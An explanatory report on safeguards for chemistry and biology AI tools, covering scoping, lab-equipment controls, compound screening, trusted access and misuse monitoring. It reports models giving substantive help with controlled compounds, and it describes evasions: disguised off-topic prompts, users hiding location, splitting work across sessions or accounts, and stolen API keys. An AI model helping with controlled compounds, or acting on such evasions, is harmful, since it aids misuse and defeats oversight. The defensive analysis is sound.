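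A developer can avoid this problem by setting different rules for different accounts. Anthropic's list of protections against chemical and biological misuse includes controls on who is exempt from the classifiers, and approved life scientists who use Mythos get looser classifiers. The toxicologist's request then goes through because of the account it came from, so this approach depends on somebody having checked that account beforehand.

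## Limiting a chemistry platform's scope, tools and equipment

A classifier has to score every request that reaches it, including requests the product was never meant to handle. An operator can reduce this problem by building a product that does less, which is called platform scoping. For example, an assistant for first-year students does not need to search patents or run a reactor, so the operator can leave out both capabilities.

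An operator can limit a chemistry platform in four main ways. It can state the product's purpose in its instructions to the model, choose which documents the model may search, choose which tools the model may call, and require a person's approval before equipment does anything. The stated purpose limits the model only if the model follows it, while software can enforce the other three whatever the model writes. Limiting documents is a weaker control than it looks, because a model that can search only a course manual can still use all the chemistry it learned in training.

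### Why a stated purpose is not enough

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a framework for enforcing policies on generative AI, uses the term "Pretty Please enforcement" for rules that exist only in the text given to the model.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well assistants follow such rules. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, each with a stated purpose and a list of forbidden topics. They asked each assistant questions within its purpose, harmless exam questions outside it, and the same exam questions rewritten to look as if they fell within it. These are some of the results in English.

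| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

These are 2025 models, and the best of them already did well. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra almost always follows its operator's instructions, even when an attacker tries to talk it out of them. But a perfectly obedient model can still answer a disguised question, because the disguise misleads it about whether the rule applies.

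Answering one off-topic question also made a model more likely to answer others. When Llama-3.3 played a human resources assistant, it refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one.

Operators often respond to such failures by making the instructions stricter. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tests the effect of this on 13 models, using eight kinds of instruction. It uses two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to say they noticed it. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve.

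*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, while a lower *c* means only that it refuses more requests of both kinds. Instructions that stressed refusal gave an average *c* of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for instructions that stressed direct answers. The instructions had much less effect on *d*′, which depended mostly on the model.

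For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, typical of the study, that change in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. Stricter wording therefore works much like a lower threshold on a classifier. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test chemistry. Their result is firmest for open-weight models, because they gave the three leading commercial models only 28 to 30 requests each.

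Lei and colleagues found a similar drawback when they added a reminder of the instructions after each question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it accepted almost as many legitimate questions as before. But Gemma-3 (27B) accepted only 37% of in-scope questions, down from 74%.

A written purpose is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to write, keeps ordinary conversations on topic and helps the model anticipate what users are likely to need. But the operator shouldn't rely on it to prevent anything that would be serious even if it happened only once.

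### Keeping capability apart from permission

This became a practical problem for chemists in 2023, when ChemCrow gave a language model access to chemistry software and Coscientist connected GPT-4 to web search, code and automated laboratory equipment. Coscientist planned and ran experiments, including a series that improved the conditions for a widely used type of reaction. Its creators also tested it for dual use. *ChemGuard-MS* reports that they found safety training tied to a compound's name could fail when the compound appeared under another identifier.

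Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) argue in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that a laboratory should separate capability from permission. The model may be able to plan a reaction, but its output should not have the authority to start one. That authority should come from a separate component that is not just another language model. They list controls that can do this, and each has a different gap.

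| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Rejects any command or method that nobody has approved | Harmful use of an approved method |
| Inventory limit | Restricts which chemicals a job can use, and how much | Materials from outside the inventory |
| Incompatibility check | Rejects combinations known to react dangerously | Combinations missing from its tables |
| Hardware limit | Keeps temperature, pressure and similar settings within range | A reaction that is dangerous within that range |
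| Staged approval | Makes a person agree before a hazardous or costly step | A reviewer who approves without reading |
| Audit log | Records each request and what happened | Anything that needs stopping at the time |
| Emergency stop | Halts the work by a route the model cannot block | Harm done before anyone uses it |

An allow-list works best when the approved commands are narrow. In *PUDA* (2026), a system for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment, the agent picks a named command and supplies the settings, but it cannot rewrite the code that drives the device. Someone can review a command like "heat to 60 degrees" in advance, whereas approving "run this program" would let the agent do almost anything.

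Incompatibility checks can run before any liquid moves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulated laboratory that records the volume of each container and includes a table of which chemicals react badly together. The simulation rejects any plan that would overfill a flask or combine two reagents listed in the table as incompatible. *Safe-SDL* (2026) explains that software has to do this because ordinary laboratory safety rules rely on a person being present to notice problems, and an automated laboratory may be unattended.

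The main risk with staged approval is that the machine does something other than what a person approved. *LAP* (2026), a proposed standard for communication between agents and instruments, ties each approval to one instrument, one operation and the exact settings. If the agent changes the temperature after a chemist has signed off, the approval no longer matches and the instrument rejects it. Each approval also works only once, so the agent cannot use it to repeat the step.

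These limits are useful even if every user is honest. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), from a physics laboratory, assumes that the agent means no harm but may reason badly or read a log file containing misleading text. A filter therefore has to authorize every call to the equipment. Anthropic takes a related approach in its Model Hardware Standard, which it opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Each device gets a standard driver and a file listing what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Anthropic still sees a need for expert oversight. At the drug company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude recognize that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors.

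### A test on a real instrument

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried several of these controls together at the University of Toronto. People prepared 28 small reaction mixtures to find the best way to make a dye. An AI agent then decided the order in which to measure them on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its parts by mass.

Before the agent could run this campaign, a researcher had to approve its goal, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the samples it could use. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's ability to act. The agent had no direct access to the instrument. Software on the laboratory's server compared each request with the approved limits, and a separate service on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on its list, that nobody else was using the instrument,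 and that the queue had room.

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. In one case the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it. When the software refused, the agent posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 calls were duplicates, clashed with another session or came when the queue was full. At one point the researcher sent no messages for almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and stayed within its limits.

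The system therefore coped with ordinary mistakes, but nobody in the trial was trying to misuse it, and it had important gaps. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the database record, bypassing the approval step. Anyone with write access to the database could change a limit in the same way.

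The team also never tested the emergency stop, which was designed to refuse further submissions. That would be enough for a measuring instrument, but a reactor that is already overheating needs a stop that acts on the equipment itself.

The largest gap for dual-use chemistry is that the checks controlled which requests reached the instrument but did not assess whether the experiment was hazardous. If a researcher had approved a dangerous experiment, the software would have run it. A chemistry platform therefore also needs to check the compound and what the user wants to do with it.

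### What 22 models did with risky compounds

*ChemGuard-MS* covers both the problem and a possible control. In June 2026 it tested 22 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It used 100 risk-group compounds, which official or scientific sources had marked as a concern, and 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in a standard set of toxicity tests. Each model was given four separate tasks for each compound: identify it, describe what it does, help make or obtain it, and suggest a different structure with the same effect. People labelled the 26,400 responses.

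| Response | Risk-group compounds | Reference compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned legal or regulatory status when identifying the compound | 64.9% | 5.5% |
| Gave substantive help with making or obtaining it | 74.8% | 90.5% |
| Explicitly refused to help make or obtain it | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Suggested an alternative structure | 93.3% | 95.3% |

The models helped somewhat less often with the risky compounds, but still about three times in four. The rate varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with all 100 risk-group compounds, GPT-5.5 with 34 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 10. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested alternative structures for 95 of the 100, so it was cautious about one kind of request but not about another that might matter as much.

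Recognizing that a compound was controlled made little difference to how often models gave practical help. They gave it in 73.2% of cases when they had mentioned the compound's legal status and in 77.8% when they had not. The difference of 4.7 percentage points could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 17 points less help to 8 points more). The two tasks took place in separate conversations, so the models were not ignoring a warning they had just given.

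The labels recorded whether a model gave substantive help, not whether the help would have worked. The compounds are also a poor basis for judging how models respond to requests about chemical weapons. Medicines and new recreational drugs made up 88.5% of the collection the researchers assembled, and only 36 of its 3,819 source records carried a Chemical Weapons Convention label. Models may well be stricter about nerve agents than about an obscure stimulant.

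In a smaller test, the researchers asked eight models directly whether four legally listed precursors were precursors. The models said yes in 44 of 64 answers, but only 7 answers named a suitable law or control list. An operator that needs to know a compound's legal status should look it up in a database instead of asking the model.

### Screening the compound and the action

*ChemGuard-MS* moves the decision outside the model. Before any tool can run, its control screens the compound, classifies what the user wants to do, and combines the two results.

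The software screens the compound by looking it up in a registry of controlled substances and calculating four scores. The first measures how closely the structure resembles controlled compounds, and the second compares basic properties such as molecular weight. The other two predict, by different methods, whether the compound acts on any of 12 human proteins, mostly ones that psychoactive drugs affect.

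The scores use different scales, so the software converts each one into a measure of how unusual it would be for an ordinary compound. If *k* of *n* ordinary compounds score at least as high as the new one, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *n*)

The software adds up −ln *p* for the four scores and flags the compound if the total passes a threshold. If only three of 399 ordinary compounds match a score, that score has *p* = 0.01 and adds 4.6 to the total. Two such scores are enough for a flag, because the threshold was about 8.25. The researchers chose the threshold to flag at most 5% of a second group of ordinary compounds.

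A small language model then sorts the request into one of four classes: descriptive (information), protective (how to stay safe), transformative (help making or changing a compound) or acquisition (help getting a compound). The model classifies the request twice, once in plain wording and once in an academic style. The outcome depends on both results, so a single misreading is less likely to let a request through.

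| What the user wants | Compound flagged | Compound clear | Evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or protection, in both readings | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| To make or obtain it, in both readings | Intercept | Allow | Hold for review |
| The two readings disagree | Intercept | Hold for review | Hold for review |

Someone can therefore ask how to store a controlled compound safely, even though the software has flagged it. If the software cannot read the structure, it always holds the request.

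The main test combined 64 request wordings with 82 risk-group compounds and 410 reference compounds. The system intercepted 93.9% of requests to make or obtain a risk-group compound and held the rest, so it let none through. It allowed 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests. But it also intercepted or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain reference compounds, which would seriously inconvenience chemists who make compounds for a living.

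Most of that nuisance looks fixable. The system intercepted requests for only 17 of the 410 reference compounds. It held requests for another 86 because it could not establish the compound's identity or confirm its source records, and better records would clear many of those without weakening the screen. The losses among descriptive requests all came from two wordings, one about editing an existing summary and the other about explaining the fields on an approval form for obtaining a sample. The form wording, which is a routine type of question for a compliance officer, failed for almost half of the compounds.

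The 93.9% depends heavily on the registry, a partial federal list from September 2026. The United States began controlling all 82 risk-group compounds after 2016, so the system only had to look up the 59 that were on the list. The four scores, which used data from before 2016, flagged 52 of the 82, or 63%.

A second test shows more clearly how the software handles new compounds. For 132 past decisions to control a compound, the researchers screened the compound using only the lists available before the decision. In 25 cases there were too few earlier compounds for comparison. In the other 107, the software used structure and basic properties, and caught 57 of 58 compounds with a familiar scaffold (the framework of rings at a molecule's core) but only 33 of 49 with a new one. Adding the predictions about human proteins gained one detection and lost two.

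No request to make those compounds got through in the historical test either, but only because the system held every one it did not intercept. It also held requests for ordinary compounds, because it had no registry to clear them. An operator can make this screen safe against new structures by sending nearly all synthesis requests to human review, but few laboratories could tolerate that for long.

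The system has not yet controlled a real laboratory. The test used simulated tool calls, and the system blocked every call whose request it had intercepted or held. None of the 64 request wordings appeared in the training data, but the researchers had examined them during development, and 64 is few compared with what chemists type. The protein predictions are aimed at drugs, so the system might catch a toxic industrial gas only if it is on the registry.

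Even so, judging the compound and the action separately is better than using a general-purpose classifier. One of the three classifiers the researchers tried blocked more requests about harmless compounds than about risky ones. Separate steps also make errors easier to fix, because when the system holds a harmless request, the operator can see whether the registry, the scores or the interpretation of the request caused the error.

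### One model on two platforms

Suppose a software company builds a teaching assistant for a university and a development platform for a company that makes chemicals in bulk. Both products use the same model, so they have the same knowledge and refusal training.

The teaching assistant can search the course manual and the university's safety rules, look up reference data and do calculations, but it is not connected to equipment or purchasing. The process-chemistry platform can search the company's procedures and stock records, model how a reaction heats up, and send jobs to an automated reactor. It screens each compound, and a chemist must approve each campaign on the reactor. On Kumar and colleagues' five-level scale of laboratory autonomy, the teaching assistant is at the second level, where a system can use software but not equipment. The process platform is at the third, where machines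 carry out procedures under human supervision.

| Request | Teaching assistant | Process-chemistry platform |
|---|---|---|
| Can these two wastes share a container? | Answers from the university's rules | Answers from the site's rules |
| How much cooling does a fifty-kilogram batch need? | Explains the principle, without plant data | Calculates it, after screening the product |
| Run this reaction overnight | Cannot, because it has no equipment | Runs it if the method, chemicals and amounts fit an approved campaign |
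| Order more of a Schedule 3 chemical | Cannot, because it has no purchasing tool | Drafts an order for compliance staff to approve |
| How do I make a nerve agent? | Refuses | Refuses |

The teaching assistant's limits on placing orders and running reactions are very reliable, and students lose nothing by them. The process platform cannot have the same limits, because its users need to do both. It has to rely on checks that can make mistakes, so it needs more checks and more people to handle the requests those checks put on hold.

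The university could still set too narrow a scope. Suppose the instructions permit only questions about the term's twelve experiments. A student who has spilled something from another group's bench asks what to do, and the assistant replies that it can only discuss coursework. Questions about immediate safety should be in scope on any chemistry platform, whatever else the operator leaves out.

If the process platform's scope is too narrow, people will probably work around it. If a chemist needs a measurement method that is not on the allow-list, and adding one takes three weeks, the chemist will operate the instrument by hand, with no screening and no entry in the platform's log. Something similar happened in Toronto within 20 minutes, when the approval system could not handle a reasonable change of plan. An operator should provide a quick way to request an exception and record who approved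 it.

If only instructions limit a platform's scope, a mistake by the model can set equipment running. To save money, the software company might give the university the same build as the chemical company, including the reactor connection, and instruct the model to discuss only coursework and never run equipment. This would work almost every time. But a student might present a synthesis as a homework problem, or the model might read a document containing planted instructions or misunderstand a request. The model would then send a valid command, and the reactor would carry it out. If the university's version had no password for the reactor, the same mistake would produce an error message instead.

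General-purpose tools can give an assistant access beyond its intended scope. An assistant that can write and run its own code and access the network may be able to reach a service that the operator left off the list of allowed services. The operator should judge each tool by everything it can reach, and put the final check on the device or service itself so that it covers every command, whatever its route.

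Limiting a platform's scope protects least against someone whose job gives them every permission. If a process chemist with access to the necessary chemicals, methods and reactor wants to make something harmful, each step may fall within an approved campaign. Compound screening might catch the product if it is on a list or resembles a listed compound, but otherwise the platform will handle the work as routine.

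## Verifying users and monitoring their use

A process chemist with every permission can get help with a harmful project one ordinary task at a time, without sending any single message that a classifier would block. Someone who checked the chemist's background might learn that nobody had assigned them to make the product, and someone who reviewed six months of their requests might notice that the tasks only make sense together. The model has neither kind of information, so an AI company has to collect it through its customers' accounts, by vetting people before trusting them and monitoring what they do afterwards.

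### How trusted access works

A toxicologist at a pesticide company might regularly rank compounds by how poisonous they are to people. On a public product, the classifier may block these requests or send them to a weaker model, because it cannot distinguish the toxicologist from a poisoner. Under trusted access, the toxicologist applies for an exemption and explains the work. The developer confirms the applicant's identity and that the employer makes pesticides, and asks how the company controls dangerous materials. In biology, this last check covers biosafety, the precautions that keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. A chemical company could show its storage rules and stock records instead.

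If the developer approves the application, it records the permitted use and changes the account's settings so that the classifier stops blocking those subjects. If someone with approval for pesticide safety later starts asking how to make fifty kilograms of a compound, the developer can compare the new requests with the record. Approval should also expire, because projects end and people change jobs, and riskier work justifies earlier renewal. The developer can withdraw access at any time by changing the settings back.

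The formula for a classifier's threshold helps to show what vetting achieves. In the earlier example, missing a harmful request was 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so the classifier should block any request with more than a one in a thousand chance of being harmful. Suppose that one in 500 people who ask a public chatbot for a toxicity ranking means harm. The developer should then block them all. If it vets them first, the odds of harm among the people it approves are

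odds after vetting = odds before vetting × (*m* / *h*)

where *m* is the share of malicious applicants who pass and *h* is the share of honest applicants who pass. If 5% of malicious applicants and 80% of honest ones pass, the odds fall sixteenfold, to about one in 8,000, and the developer should answer.

These figures are invented, but the formula shows two problems that real programmes face. A fifth of the honest applicants cannot use the model for their work. And if malicious applicants are as likely to pass as honest ones, *m* equals *h* and the vetting achieves nothing.

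### The programmes on offer

OpenAI limits its special access programme for life science research to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Before granting access, it considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Its models can give approved users more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks and continues to monitor for abuse.

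OpenAI also has a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. In *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* (October 2026), the company announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, which apply as a group.

Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026 the company was still setting up access for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. By November life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

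| | OpenAI's special access | GPT-Rosalind academic plan | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Selected institutions with service agreements | Eligible academic laboratories | Life scientists at vetted organisations |
| How they apply | Through their OpenAI account representative | On behalf of the laboratory | Through the verification programme |
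| What they get | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | A model and tools made for the life sciences | Mythos, the general model with looser safeguards |

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, so that a security team can apply for the level that suits its work. Each tier includes Anthropic's most capable models. A chemistry programme could also use tiers, with a lower one for people who only need toxicity predictions and a higher one for laboratories that do defence research on scheduled chemicals. With a single tier, the developer would have to give a pesticide toxicologist more access than the job requires or give a defence laboratory too little.

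Verifying a scientist's identity does not by itself loosen any restrictions. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists in August, it verified principal investigators, who lead laboratories, and let them add their staff and students to a subscription plan. Biologists and chemists who passed this check were still limited to the company's Opus models.

Letting the head of a laboratory add its members is still sensible, and an access programme could copy it. A supervisor is much more likely than an AI company to know whether a new doctoral student has a reason to ask about a toxin. But the company then relies on every supervisor to choose members carefully and remove them when they leave.

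### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the clearest public example of the same weights deployed with two levels of protection. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows the same pattern.

A physicist might never notice whether they had Fable or Mythos, but a protein designer could find Fable unusable. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, with the gap coming from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For designing new proteins that bind to a target, it published a score only for Mythos (85.1%, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1).

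With a single model, the developer doesn't have to train and maintain two, and can move a customer from one level to the other without changing the weights.

Vetted users still get whatever caution the developer has trained into the weights. If the model has learned to refuse a certain kind of toxicology question, switching off a classifier will not help an approved toxicologist who asks it. The developer can train the model to respond to information about the user, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-6 Astra stricter with flagged accounts. If it doesn't do this, it should put rules that differ between users in the classifiers. The developer can also build a dedicated model like GPT-Rosalind with its own refusal training, but then it has a second model to test.

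The second consequence is that an attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers does not need to pass any vetting, because Fable's weights contain everything that Mythos can do. Trusted access therefore cannot replace good classifiers on the public version and only makes strict ones more tolerable.

### Chemists outside the life sciences

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* names two fields for its verification programmes, cybersecurity and life sciences research. OpenAI's special access programme and GPT-Rosalind are also for the life sciences. A medicinal chemist should qualify as a life scientist, but someone who develops paints, solvents or battery materials has no programme that names their field.

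The wording of Anthropic's August announcement shows how chemists can fall into this gap. It put researchers in biology and chemistry under the same restriction, but described the planned access programme as one for life sciences professionals. This left it unclear whether some of the affected chemists would be eligible.

Many of them may no longer need one, because a battery chemist's questions might rarely trigger Fable's current safeguards. The gap matters more for those in other industries whose work overlaps with toxicology, such as people who test flame retardants or set exposure limits for factory workers. If the safeguards often interfere with their work, their employers could ask the developer whether a life sciences programme would accept them.

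A programme for chemists would need different evidence from one for biologists. The Chemical Weapons Convention may help, because member states already require declarations from some sites that make or use scheduled chemicals. An applicant could show that its national authority knows about the site. But many honest chemists work in small laboratories that fall below the declaration thresholds and would have no such evidence. In those cases, the developer would have to rely more on the institution's safety officer, who is also well placed to confirm what the applicant works on.

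### What people do over time

Vetting establishes who holds an account at the time of the check. Monitoring is meant to detect later changes and harmful projects that no single request reveals. Automated systems search stored conversations for patterns across days and accounts, and a person reviews what they flag. If the reviewer confirms the concern, the company can restrict or close the accounts and warn other companies or the authorities.

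Some of the clearest examples come from outside biology and chemistry. Anthropic's threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One user in Russia had Claude help with purchasing work, such as looking up suppliers, requesting quotes and drafting tender documents. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane, but the same user also wrote briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Someone gathering chemicals and equipment for a weapon might similarly make a series of routine requests, with the one revealing document elsewhere in the account.

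Linking related accounts can matter as much as reviewing each one. A group building software for attack drones had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so an analyst who examined those eight would have found nothing wrong. In a case involving guided weapons, the users split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

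Monitoring also has to account for people using accounts that aren't theirs. Criminals who broke into several companies stole one target's API keys, the secret codes that software uses to identify itself to an AI service. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would not have stopped them, because the legitimate customer had already passed it. If that customer had also been given trusted access, the criminals might have gained its looser safeguards.

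A change in behaviour can reveal that an API key has been stolen. For example, someone might use a coatings company's key, previously used for product data sheets, to ask about toxins at three in the morning from another country. Detecting the change requires a record of the account's normal use. It also helps if each person or piece of software has its own key. If forty students share one through the department's laboratory assistant, unusual requests are harder to spot, and the university may have to cut off everyone's access to stop one person.

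Some accounts relay requests from many people, so the name on the account does not identify who is asking. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi and did not know that Anthropic was receiving their data.

### Five cases from biology

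The same threat report contains five cases of biological research that Anthropic thought could support weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and of many of the biological agents. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

In the first case, in May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can inform vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, although they planned to work at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had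 blocked every related exchange.

The investigation found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its developers had also built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic later found that Claude had helped edit the chikungunya group's research outputs, which suggests that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

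In the second case, a researcher outside the United States was studying how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while hiding their location and using an anonymous email address. Their plans included genetic changes associated with spread through the air, and judging by the data, their group probably had access to real virus samples. The research could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

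Anthropic's classifiers kept this researcher on two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that they mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. These models had fewer safeguards, so the restriction did not stop the work, but it limited how much Claude contributed.

In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. The stated aim of the research was to find out which viral genes disable the immune system and to confirm that deleting one of them weakens the virus in mice. Because of that stated aim, the classifiers did not block the work. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's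 effect.

The last two cases are the closest to chemistry because they involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for generating improved versions. The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis, some derived from export-controlled toxins. The other researcher used computers to redesign several toxins for a national research programme, also with largely medical aims. This researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

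That instruction is suspicious, but scientists also hide details to protect unpublished results. In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. It could establish that violation without determining what the research was for.

### What the cases establish

The cases show that people evaded access controls to use Claude for research with dangerous applications, sometimes at institutions with state or military links. They do not establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", which overstates the evidence, but it also reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

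Hiding one's location is a good reason to close an account under Anthropic's rules, but it is weak evidence of bad intent. In a country where Anthropic offers no service, a scientist studying crop diseases would have to disguise their location just as a weapon maker would. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

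Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's account. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained about this and said the media repeated the company's claims uncritically. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic chose the cases, interpreted them and left out most of the details a virologist would need to dispute its interpretation. But publishing the names of scientists who may have done nothing wrong would be worse. Anthropic could instead let independent experts examine the cases in confidence.

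Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities. Its classifier let through most of the work in those cases by design, because it was built to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, and these researchers were designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked people developing painkillers.

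These cases are good evidence that a classifier should be supplemented with information about the user, but weaker evidence that vetting would have sorted these users correctly. They appear to have been real scientists affiliated with real institutions, so a check on credentials alone might have approved them. Anthropic was concerned mostly about which institution or country the work was connected to, along with the content of documents it saw only because it was monitoring. A programme designed with these cases in mind would therefore check who runs and funds the research, and would keep monitoring after approval.

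### The dispute over stored conversations

Monitoring use over time requires keeping conversations. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June 2026, and many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model under that rule. The Stack also reported that the policy had deterred enterprise customers.

Their objection was partly practical. A company that lets another supplier store its data may have to update contracts and notify all its customers. Rules also limit who may read some material, such as reports on drug safety or confidential legal advice.

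Anthropic says that it wanted the data to detect misuse and has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Customers who accept this still have another reason for caution. In the threat report, Anthropic describes secrets that researchers accidentally disclose as a source of valuable defensive information, and argues that AI companies now have insight into threats that governments lack. That may help prevent an attack, but honest laboratories share their unpublished work with the same monitoring systems and might be uneasy about a supplier that sees so much.

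In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Eight members of a banking security group worked with Anthropic for months on questions such as who controls the encryption keys and the data, and when a human may look at that data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

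When the logs are in the customer's own cloud, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons and signs of a stolen credential. The customer's staff investigate any flags, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs. Customers choose whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storage.

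This arrangement works well against a stolen key or a rogue employee, because the customer is a victim and wants to know. A pharmaceutical company's reviewers can also check a flag against projects Anthropic doesn't know about. But the arrangement offers little protection against a customer that is itself misusing the model. If the platform in the chikungunya case had received its own flags, its developers would presumably have used them to get better at evading detection. Anthropic should therefore offer the system only to organisations it has good reason to trust, and should keep some way to act if a customer ignores serious alerts.

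Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, even though Anthropic argues that effective detection requires keeping data for a meaningful period. In November the system was not yet available for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic required 30-day retention for Mythos by default, but let eligible customers in the cybersecurity programme keep zero retention if they already had it. These exceptions carry some risk, since users in the chikungunya case used zero retention to hide their activity. Anthropic has accepted that risk to keep customers who could not otherwise use the models.

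### Who gets in, and who decides

Vetting tends to favour large institutions. A university with a legal department, a biosafety committee and an OpenAI account representative can apply for special access much more easily than a two-person company. The privacy arrangements also tend to favour large institutions. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with a quarter of the Fortune 100, and a small laboratory may not have the staff to review its own alerts.

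Some of this difference reflects real risk, since an institution with trained safety staff is better able to prevent accidents and theft. But developers can reduce the rest of the difference. OpenAI's academic plan helps with cost, and a developer could let a university or professional society vouch for small laboratories it already inspects. Developers could also ask for less evidence from people who need only a small exemption.

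Country restrictions are harder to defend as a judgement about individuals. A scientist who wants to treat chikungunya, which has no licensed therapy, may live in a country where the disease circulates but the company offers no service, and no evidence about their work would gain them access. The restriction also pushes honest researchers towards resellers, whose shared accounts make everyone harder to monitor.

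A developer can reply that it has few ways to verify what happens inside a laboratory when a hostile government directs the work. For example, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers. Anthropic notes that most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the overall goal. Those researchers would have sincerely given reassuring answers if a developer had interviewed them.

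Biopreparat also supports the broader objection that credentials do not prove good purpose. A doctorate and a university address show that someone can do the work, which makes them more dangerous if they mean harm. This objection is strong against vetting that stops at credentials, but less persuasive against a programme that limits approval to a stated project and compares later use with it, because a dishonest applicant then has to keep up the deception for months under a real name. Some people will manage it, so even approved users should not get help with making weapons. OpenAI's special access programme still blocks such help.

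The last objection is that a private company should not decide who may do research with a powerful scientific tool. Companies that sell chemicals already refuse some customers, and somebody has to decide who may use a model before it goes on sale. But a chemist turned down by one supplier can often try another, while only a few companies have the strongest models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the programmes that its threat report recommends.

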